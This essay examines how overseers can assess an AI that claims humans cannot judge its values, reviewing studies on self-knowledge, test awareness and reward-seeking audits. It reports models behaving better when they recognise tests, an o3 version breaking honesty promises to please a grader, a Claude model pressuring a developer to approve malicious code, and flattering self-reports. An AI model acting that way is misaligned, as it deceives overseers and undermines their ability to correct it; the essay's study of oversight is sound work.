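# How overseers should respond when an AI says humans cannot judge its values

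## The claim and what it can mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does, correct it, and stop it if necessary. This assumes that they can tell when the system is going wrong. As AI systems overtake people in one field after another, a system may dispute that assumption and tell its overseers that they cannot judge its values. How they should respond depends first on what the claim means, and it can mean several different things.

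Suppose a health service uses an AI to divide its fixed annual budget. The AI recommends closing a programme that treats a few people with a rare disease and spending the money elsewhere. A panel of reviewers, who can reject the plan, objects that these patients have no other treatment. The AI replies that the reviewers cannot judge the values behind its choice. It does not dispute their figures, and it may well be better than any of them at forecasting what the money will buy.

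Parts of this example already exist. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold suggested that an AI might allocate a health system's resources more fairly and efficiently than people do, though senior doctors would lose some of their current discretion. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, described a pilot programme in Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65. The programme refused an 83-year-old man a steroid injection for his back three times, and he learned only at the third refusal that an AI had made the decision. The budget AI goes further by arguing with people who challenge it.

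Here, an *overseer* is a person or body, such as the review panel, with the task and the power to check, correct or stop an AI system. An overseer needs more than power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists authority, relevant skills, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation among the components of the capacity to intervene, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes understanding in its definition of oversight. In its reply, the budget AI disputes the panel's understanding but not its authority. If that challenge succeeds, the panel still has a veto but no longer knows when to use it.

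*The AI's values* are what its choices consistently favour, which may differ from what it says it favours. Economists have long distinguished revealed preferences from stated ones in this way, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. If the budget AI says it puts the sickest first but repeatedly closes small programmes for severe illness, its values are the ones its closures show. Whether it cares about anything as a person does is a separate question.

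The word "consistently" is hard to interpret because a model can favour the same principle overall while its choices vary with the setting. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 208 rare-disease dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Every model favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics, choosing it in 57 to 70 percent of the cases where it was at stake. The models mostly favoured dividing resources equally and gave less weight to need. But their choices also varied with who was deciding. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when the case gave the decision to an individual than when it gave it to a committee. The cases also differed in other ways, so some of that difference may come from their content. Still, an overseer who tests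 a system only on committee decisions may learn little about what it favours in other settings.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a less capable judge supervise a more capable system, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of the judge. Such methods are already needed. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) observes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, and asks when people should rationally defer to them. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no leading AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

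### Four readings

The AI's reply could mean that the reviewers cannot find out what its values are (the access reading), or that they can find out but cannot tell whether the values are good (competence). It could also mean that their situation as humans distorts their view (position), or that no human mind could grasp the AI's reasons (incomprehensibility). People arguing about the claim easily shift from one reading to another, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

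For the access reading to be true, the AI's values would have to leave no usable trace in anything the panel can observe. That is a demanding condition when values are patterns in choices. The panel can give the system a thousand invented budgets, change one feature at a time, and watch when the rare-disease programme closes. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, did something of this kind with 12 language models and 25 physicians. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or leaving untouched four values: autonomy (A), beneficence or the patient's good (B), nonmaleficence or the avoidance of harm (N), and justice (J). Writing Δ for the difference between the two recommendations on a given value, which runs from −2 to +2, they fitted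 the weights *w* in

log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

A large weight means that the value tends to determine the decision in cases that involve it. The weights would not measure values if the models were merely reacting to phrasing, so the researchers reworded the cases for three of the models. Rewording changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions, compared with 3 percent when they reran the same text and 23 percent when they reversed the ethical content. So the choices depend on something steadier than wording, and outsiders can measure it, at least roughly.

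The access reading would gain support if a profile measured on one set of cases failed to predict a system's choices in the next, or if the system chose differently when it could tell it was being tested. It would also gain support if the AI's own reports predicted its choices better than outsiders could, which experiments can test. If the AI has no better access to its values than the panel has, it cannot vouch for them either.

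Now suppose the panel knows exactly what the AI favours. For example, the AI counts a year of life the same whoever lives it, and adds nothing for patients who have no alternative. On the competence reading, the panel still cannot tell whether this is a good way to weigh lives. Three things would have to be true: some ways of weighing lives are better than others, the AI is better than the panel at finding them, and the panel cannot tell, even indirectly, whether the AI has found them. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, gives the fullest list of reasons to expect a gap between human and AI moral judgement. People judge a moral question differently depending on how it is framed, look for confirmation of what they already think, and cannot work through the consequences of several ethical theories at once. A superintelligence might do better in each respect. But Lu is writing about a future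 system, and denies that present language models reason morally at all.

The health budget example shows a gap in the competence argument. The AI forecasts better than the panel, but a better forecast of how many people a screening service will save does not settle how to weigh them against the few whom the rare-disease programme keeps alive. Skill at forecasting may go with skill at weighing lives, but somebody has to show that it does. Consistency and confidence don't show it, because a system can be repeatedly and confidently wrong. In the tests by Chandak and colleagues, 11 of the 12 models typically gave the same answer all ten times they were given a case, and they were no less consistent where the physicians were split. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) likewise reported that chatbots choose kidney recipients faster and more confidently than doctors, but with less nuance.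 A departure from human answers doesn't settle anything by itself either, because people often disagree morally about organ allocation, as *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes.

There would be better evidence for the competence reading if the reviewers' verdicts changed with the order of the options, or if they could not spot a planted flaw in a moral argument. They may also be unable to recognise a better moral judge without already having that judge's insight, a problem that philosophers discuss for human experts too.

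The position reading is that the panel's standpoint keeps it from judging the AI's values. Lu calls humans "inherently anthropocentric" and thinks they cannot validate an ethics that includes non-human minds, because they have no experience of what such minds are like. That may be right, but it has little to do with a rare-disease programme. Price and Vold make a more relevant point, that people are tribal and find it very easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. The AI's claim would follow only if such a distortion affected every possible human reviewer and resisted correction by people who knew about it. Much of the apparent evidence doesn't show this. For example, senior doctors stand to lose discretion to an AI allocator, which is a reason to be wary of a panel made up of senior doctors, but not of one that includes patients and nurses. An error that ran in the same direction in every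 group of reviewers, and persisted after they were warned about it, would be much stronger evidence. The AI also has a position, since a developer trained it for the developer's own purposes, and the same test applies to its verdicts.

The most extreme possibility is that a superintelligence might devise ethical models too abstract for people to grasp, which Lu compares to ants trying to grasp human morality. This incomprehensibility reading concerns reasons, so it can be true even if the access reading is false. The panel might predict every closure without understanding why closing is right. The reading is true only if no explanation could make the reasons clear to people, however long it was and however much other AI systems helped. Evidence for this is hard to get, because reviewers may also fail to understand when the AI has explained its reasons badly or there are no good reasons. Evidence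 against it is easier to get. If reviewers can follow an explanation and use it to predict closures they haven't yet seen, at least part of the reasoning is within their reach. Much of a budget recommendation also consists of ordinary parts, such as patient numbers and survival rates, which the panel can check even if it can't understand the rest.

### No right to judge, and judging badly

Two other statements sound like the AI's claim but are different from it. One is that humans have no *right* to judge the AI's values. A person can have the ability to judge without the right, and vice versa. A health economist from abroad may judge the closure better than anyone on the panel but have no standing to decide it, while a patients' representative may weigh the options badly and still be entitled to a vote. *Environmental sustainability and the limits of healthcare resource allocation* explains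 why health services work this way. There is no value-free way to divide the money, people disagree about the trade-offs, and a fair process, usually a democratic one, lets those who lose accept the result. On that account, the panel's authority does not depend on its being the best judge available. Proof that the AI weighs lives better would be an important reason to listen to it, but would not by itself give it the right to decide.

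The other statement is that humans judge *imperfectly*. This is certainly true, but it is a much weaker claim than "cannot". The verdicts of someone who cannot judge are no better than coin tosses, while a judge who is right 60 percent of the time is poor but useful. If 25 reviewers each get 60 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote gets about 85 percent right. Shared mistakes don't cancel out in this way, which is why the position reading, with its distortion common to all humans, is a more serious threat than a list of individual human failings. Even a shared bias leaves judges with some ability if they can estimate its size and direction, as one can with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

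The study by Chandak and colleagues illustrates what imperfect judges can and cannot do. Eight physicians relabelled the 50 cases without seeing the original labels, and they agreed with one another only 59 percent of the time. The researchers then recalculated every model's profile from the new labels. The order of the models, from closest to the physician panel to furthest away, stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.788, where 1 means an identical order. However, the complete ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The physicians could therefore say fairly reliably which systems were unusual, but not how a given system ranked its values. Even the stable results could be wrong, because the physicians may share a mistake. Still, it is wrong to say that people "cannot judge" a system's values when they can answer one question about those values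 but not another.

### Why the claim deserves a hearing

The panel would be wrong to dismiss the AI's reply as impudence, because the human record in ethics is poor. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) argues that present-day society is probably committing some large-scale wrong without knowing it. One of its arguments is inductive. Almost every past society had horrific moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible seem to have been sincere. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Their confidence was not evidence that they were right, and it is hard to see why confidence today would be better evidence.

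Williams's other argument is arithmetical. If someone is 95 percent sure of each of 15 independent moral propositions, such as that present rates of imprisonment are not catastrophically wrong, the chance that all 15 are true is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46 percent. That person should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one is false. The chance that all are true is higher if the propositions tend to be true or false together, though Williams thinks that a full list would be much longer than 15 and that many items on it deserve less than 95 percent confidence.

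Both arguments assume that there are moral facts, and both support much less than the AI claims. They make it likely that the panel is wrong about something, but not that it is wrong about this programme or that the AI is right. They also do not show that people are unable to judge, since people eventually recognised slavery as an abomination. Williams himself recommends more intellectual progress, which would be pointless if people were incapable of it.

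The claim has more force because some people hope to build a system that could make it truthfully. Price and Vold want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", because people fall so far short of the standards they would set for a machine. They add that people could not trust even their own AI if they had taught it that not all suffering matters. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, the AI company Anthropic allows that it might want Claude's understanding of ethics to exceed that of its makers one day. If a developer succeeds, its system will sometimes disagree with its overseers and be right. It may then tell them so in the same words that a system with bad values would use. Anthropic concedes that humans "can't yet verify" whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough to justify trusting its judgement.

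## Whether an AI knows its own values better than outsiders can

On the access reading, the budget AI is telling the panel that the panel cannot find out what the AI's values are. The reply also suggests that the AI can see from the inside what lies behind its recommendations, while the panel sees only the recommendations. This is easy to believe because people normally accept each other's reports about themselves, such as having a headache, without proof. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model has any such authority about itself, and most of the useful ones date from 2025 and 2026.

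### What privileged access requires

*Privileged access* is a way of knowing one's own states that an equally well-informed outsider lacks. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use an example to show why the comparison with an outsider matters. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say correctly whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. They therefore count an AI as introspecting only if it uses a process that gives more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get from any process using the same amount of computation or less.

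The condition about computation is there because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could run the copy and learn whatever the original can report. It also means that privileged access wouldn't be enough to make the access reading true, since an AI might know with little computation what its overseers could still find out with far more.

An AI's correct description of itself is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. A person who predicts that she will be up before noon tomorrow is probably right, but a stranger who made the same prediction about her would probably be right too. Language models learn from a lot of text about AI assistants, so a model that describes itself as polite, cautious and eager to help may be describing AI assistants in general. The description will fit because the model is one of them.

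Song and colleagues tested models' self-knowledge using a simple internal setting, the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were judging by the style of the sentence, which outsiders can also see. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and neither kind of judgement was better than chance.

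### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

A model might know its values better than its temperature, which is a technical setting. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how a model's behaviour varies from one situation to another, which is much closer to what "values" means here. It used nine behavioural evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, giving in to users, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking policies. It covered twelve models from six developers, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

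Each evaluation has many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for instance, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in that subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each condition and computed the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track them at all.

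The study is informative mainly because of its controls. The researchers asked the questions about "you" again about "capable AI agents in general", and they checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour of the model under test. They also gave a model's record of past behaviour to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which served as an outside analyst. A model with privileged access to itself should do better than these substitutes.

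| What the predictor sees | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

Direct self-report was almost useless. More information improved everyone's predictions. When models could see the exact test items, they predicted themselves no better than when they were asked about AI agents in general; the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. The outside analyst read the models' records better than the models did, by a margin unlikely to be chance. The useful information was therefore in the record, and having produced that record gave a model no advantage.

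The +0.35 figure needs a little caution because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of the errors in individual forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem in another comparison by checking whose behaviour each model's answers fitted best. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

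One might object that models behave so much alike that there was nothing special for any of them to know. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²

Here *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. The share was only about 0.04 for capability, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 on evaluations of whether agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) break the policies they work under. On the two evaluations of this kind, models did better when asked about themselves (+0.11 and +0.22) than when asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and +0.02). This is the study's most favourable result for self-knowledge,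 but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's rates about as well as its own answers did (+0.24 and +0.21), which is hard to explain if the models were relying on introspection.

A small positive result also held up under a stricter test. After the researchers removed everything that the other models' average behaviour could predict, a model's answers about the exact items still added a little predictive power, with a correlation of +0.12. The researchers point out that this could be self-knowledge or just a good reading of the items.

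Asking models about themselves, rather than about a generic agent, did make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates 0.15 lower than a generic agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they had only a description, and 0.09 lower when they saw the items. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their main findings. Still, if the panel wants to know whether the budget AI would hide an unwelcome forecast, it may get a franker answer by asking what AI systems in general would do.

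In this study, the frontier models' self-reports were only 0.02 more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a modest improvement, and developers have since released stronger models. Training did not solve the problem either. When the researchers trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the training. The researchers could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, but the panel should not rely on the reports in either case.

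### Where models have described themselves correctly

In 2024, Binder and colleagues did find evidence of privileged access, in roughly the sense that Song and colleagues define. They fine-tuned models to predict their own responses and found that a model did this better than another model that had the same information about it. But a model can predict a single response by working out, in effect, what it would answer. A value is a pattern across many situations, and Blandfort and Pawar think that no single run of the model contains such a pattern. If they are right, a model that predicts its next answer well could still be bad at saying what it generally favours.

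The experiments that come closest to values are those on trained decision weights. Plunkett and colleagues began this work in 2025, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended it. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, was choosing between washing machines, and each machine had five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers drew the character's preferences at random and scored each machine by

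*U*(*x*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>5</sub>*z*<sub>5</sub>

where *z* is the level of an attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *p* is the weight that the character gives it. During training the model saw only pairs of machines and the right choices, never the weights. The researchers then asked it, in a separate conversation, to state the weights. Common sense could not supply the answer, because the weights were random.

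The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. Early in training, the weights behind its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with those behind its choices. By a later stage, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately, and two of them gave reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

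Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a link between choices and reports inside the models by estimating how much each part of the trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that an accurate report can come from the same internal source as the choice it describes, rather than matching it by chance.

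This is good evidence that a model can learn to state what drives its choices, but not that it knows something outsiders can't find out. The researchers used ordinary statistics to recover the weights from the model's choices, which is how they knew which reports were accurate. The early-stage model also gives the panel reason for caution, because an AI that divides a budget consistently and well may still be unable to say what it is weighing, and no one would discover that its description was wrong without comparing it with its choices.

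Lindsey, at Anthropic, reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect interference with their internal activity. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and then asked the model whether it noticed anything. The evidence of interference was in the activations, so an outsider who read only the conversation could not have seen it.

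Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute what such a success shows, because a model might notice something unusual without recognising that someone had tampered with its activations. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and asked four openly available models to tell these apart from real injections. The models often reported an injection when there was none. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to their activations, so the Claude results might survive this check. They also re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

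Singh and colleagues count a system as introspecting only if it represents its own states as states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would not qualify, however accurate it was. An overseer can use a less demanding standard. Drivers rightly rely on a fuel gauge even though it has no concept of fuel. The panel needs to know whether the AI's reports carry reliable information about its values that the panel couldn't get as easily in another way. So far, the injection experiments provide no evidence about values.

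Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own workings, such as which of many internal sub-networks had been most active on a given word. The models learned to do this, including one where a random guess would be right once in 256 tries, so developers can apparently give models some access to their own workings. But Geiping considers it unresolved whether models can introspect, and chose these facts because an outside observer with full access to the computation can verify them.

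All such experiments are limited because researchers can confirm a self-report only if they have another way of finding out the truth. They could neither confirm nor rule out that an AI knows values of its own that leave no trace for anyone else. The panel would have only the AI's word for it, and the experiments have given the panel little reason to trust that.

### Finding out without asking

Outsiders can study what a model does, as Chandak and colleagues did when they inferred the weights that models gave to four medical values. How well this works depends on how closely the test resembles the situations the model will actually face. Blandfort and Pawar also had models act in newly generated scenarios similar to those in the evaluations, and used that behaviour to forecast the evaluation results. The correlation was only +0.14, which is worse than asking the model about the exact items,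 though it reached +0.56 on one evaluation, of harmful behaviour by agents. So the panel may learn less than it hopes from a thousand invented budgets, unless they closely resemble the budgets the AI will really divide. It would be safer to rely on a record of the AI's actual recommendations.

The panel also cannot rely on what is known about other systems. The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor in the study, at +0.53, and it did not require questioning the model under test. But it failed completely on one of the policy evaluations, where models differ most. An overseer who reasons from other AI systems will therefore do well only when the system being judged resembles them.

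A harder problem is that two systems with different aims may behave identically. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and a model that aims only for a good score will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so overseers cannot tell them apart by watching them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this by changing what the model believes.

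They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents the grader liked one style of programming and the users liked the opposite style. In the other copy's documents the preferences were the other way round. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question:

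gap = logit *R*(grader for, users against) − logit *R*(grader against, users for)

*R* is the rate at which a copy used the style. The logit turns this rate into log-odds, so changes near 0 or 100 percent still count. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, not how AI models behave, so the models were not copying an example.

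The researchers first tried the method on models whose objectives they had planted. They trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. An earlier form of the test, which described only one party's wishes, had failed to tell such models apart. For example, a model trained to please the leadership would read that European law favoured a certain style, conclude that the leadership must want to comply, and adopt the style. When the test described two parties with opposed wishes, it identified the planted objective in all three models. Such audits matter a great deal for the access reading, because they are the one situation in which outsiders know the right answer in advance and can check their methods against it.

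Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers could therefore tell, without asking the model about its values, that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

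The results hold for programming tasks and may not carry over to budgets. The method also requires retraining the model, which a hospital panel cannot do itself, so what the panel can find out depends partly on what the developer is willing to test and disclose. That is a serious obstacle, but it results from how the health service bought its AI and is weak evidence about the limits of human knowledge.

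### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen when a prompt simply stated what the grader preferred. Some models treated the statement as a trap and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. This is one reason the researchers used training to instill the beliefs instead.

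Newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a figure Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. As cheema complains, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

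In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. When one added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and tested only one added line in one environment, so peralice rightly calls it tentative.

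Even experts with good access can disagree about what a test result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Later models behaved better in such tests, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or better recognition of tests. The difference matters to an overseer because only better training would make the models safer when nobody is testing them.

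Still, peralice's result came from an outsider who changed one line and counted the outcomes. Sensitivity to tests is a pattern in behaviour, so overseers can look for it by varying the cues. Varying the cues would not expose a model that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, though its internal activity might reveal it. Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. But nobody knows how much such monitors miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

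The same report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developer's, without the company knowing. But it conceded that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Outsiders can check such an argument only as far as the developer lets them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Since a developer with full access to its own models concedes that it may have missed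 harmful tendencies, a panel of doctors and patients can't be sure of finding them all.

### What is left of the access reading

So the budget AI would be right that the panel does not know its values for certain, but wrong that the panel cannot find out anything about them. Outsiders have recovered planted objectives and measured how far a model's honesty depended on its beliefs about rewards. Their methods are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and against models that recognise tests, and only the developer can use some of them. These limits are reasons for the panel to want better tests and more access, and to put less weight on the tests it has.

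Current evidence doesn't support taking an AI's word about its values over outsiders' judgment. No experiment so far has shown that a model knows what it generally favours better than outsiders with the same information do, and in the broadest comparison an outsider with the model's record did better. If an AI advising a panel on closures says it puts the sickest patients first, the panel should treat this as a prediction and compare it with the closures the AI has recommended. Whether the values shown by those recommendations are good is a separate question.

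Future AI systems may have privileged access to their own values, but that alone would not show that humans cannot judge those values. If an AI knew its values and reported them truthfully, overseers could learn them by asking. Privileged access would be a lasting obstacle only if the AI could not or would not report its values accurately and left no other evidence that overseers could use.

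## How a novice can judge an expert

On the competence reading, reviewers who have worked out from the AI's recommendations how it weighs lives still cannot tell whether it weighs them well, because it is better at such judgements than they are. But people often find good experts in fields they know little about. A patient, for example, can choose a good surgeon without being able to operate. So even if the AI were the better judge, the reviewers might be able to find that out.

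In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form, in which a novice hears two putative experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them to judge between the experts, and cannot become an expert in time.

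For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. Doing better than most people isn't enough, since most people may be badly wrong. So an AI could weigh lives a little better than the panel and still not be an expert at it.

The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks those reasons can still have evidence that one expert's reasons are better than another's.

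If the panel consults a second AI that recommends keeping the rare-disease programme, it faces Goldman's problem with machines in place of people. However, Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that philosophers usually think testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. Bell proposes reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of where the two differ. Some of these differences greatly affect how much weight Goldman's evidence deserves.

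### How an expert's claim becomes checkable

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can assess whether it is true, and *exoteric* if novices can too. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. Goldman's example is that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Novices today can only guess whether this is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see.

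The owner of a broken air conditioner may have no idea how to fix it. A technician says that replacing a certain part will make it work, replaces the part, and the owner feels cold air. The technician's statement was esoteric before the repair, because the owner could not judge whether it was true, and became exoteric once the owner could. A single success might be luck, although there are usually too many possible repairs for guessing to work often. If the technician succeeds repeatedly, the owner can conclude, without learning anything about refrigeration, that the technician knows something about air conditioners.

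The budget AI makes many statements of this kind. For example, it may forecast that a new screening service will find 300 early cancers in its first year. The panel can't check this when it decides whether to fund the service, but a year later it can count the cancers the service found.

### Arguments and manner

A track record of this kind is one of five sources of evidence that Goldman considers. The others are the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, and signs of interest or bias.

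A novice can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises take expertise to assess. But Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how two experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can produce them too.

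Quick, fluent answers are very weak evidence when they come from a language model, which can answer almost any objection within seconds, whichever side it is on. The panel can test this by asking the budget AI to defend keeping the programme. If it does so as readily as it defended the closure, its readiness is no evidence for either. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, argues that a debate may even favour the worse side. A scientist debating a believer in a flat Earth has to keep to the facts, while the opponent can invent more bad arguments than the scientist can prepare for.

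Harris focuses mainly on displays of intellectual virtue, such as open-mindedness and humility, which some philosophers recommend as signs of reliability. Conspiracy theorists challenge scientists to debates and urge people to think for themselves. Scientists often refuse to debate them and ask the public to trust the science. Scientists have good reasons for this, because research depends on relying on others' results and not reopening every settled question, but they can look arrogant to a lay audience.

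Modesty is even easier for an AI to display, because a developer can train it to sound modest. If the budget AI admits that it may be wrong about the closure, that gives the panel no reason to trust it more. A blunt tone is equally poor evidence that its values are bad. Harris suggests that laypeople could learn to look for real virtues behind the display. The panel can do this by giving the AI patient figures that contain a serious mistake, correcting the mistake after the AI has made its recommendation, and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should.

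### Agreement and independence

Goldman argues that it can be a mistake for a novice to believe the side with more experts, even if ten support one side and two support the other. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing the followers.

Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and the second expert's believing it. The evidence from both together is

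*P*(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / *P*(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

Each ratio compares how probable an expert's support is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose each expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The first expert's support then has a ratio of 4, which raises a claim from even odds to 80 percent. If the second expert reached the same view independently, the combined ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 94 percent. But a follower is just as likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong, so the follower's ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The term also covers a follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru, as long as agreement is no more likely when the claim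 is true.

Copies of one AI model come close to this. Running the model again can average out chance variation in its answers, but a mistake that comes from its training will recur in every run. There may also be little chance variation to remove, since most of the models that Chandak and colleagues tested answered consistently. If a thousand copies of the budget AI all recommend the closure, their agreement is therefore little more evidence for it than one copy's recommendation.

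AI systems from different developers are more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. On questions with known answers, the panel can estimate how independent two systems are by checking how often the second agrees with the first when the first is wrong. The panel cannot do this for the question of how to weigh lives, because that question has no known answer.

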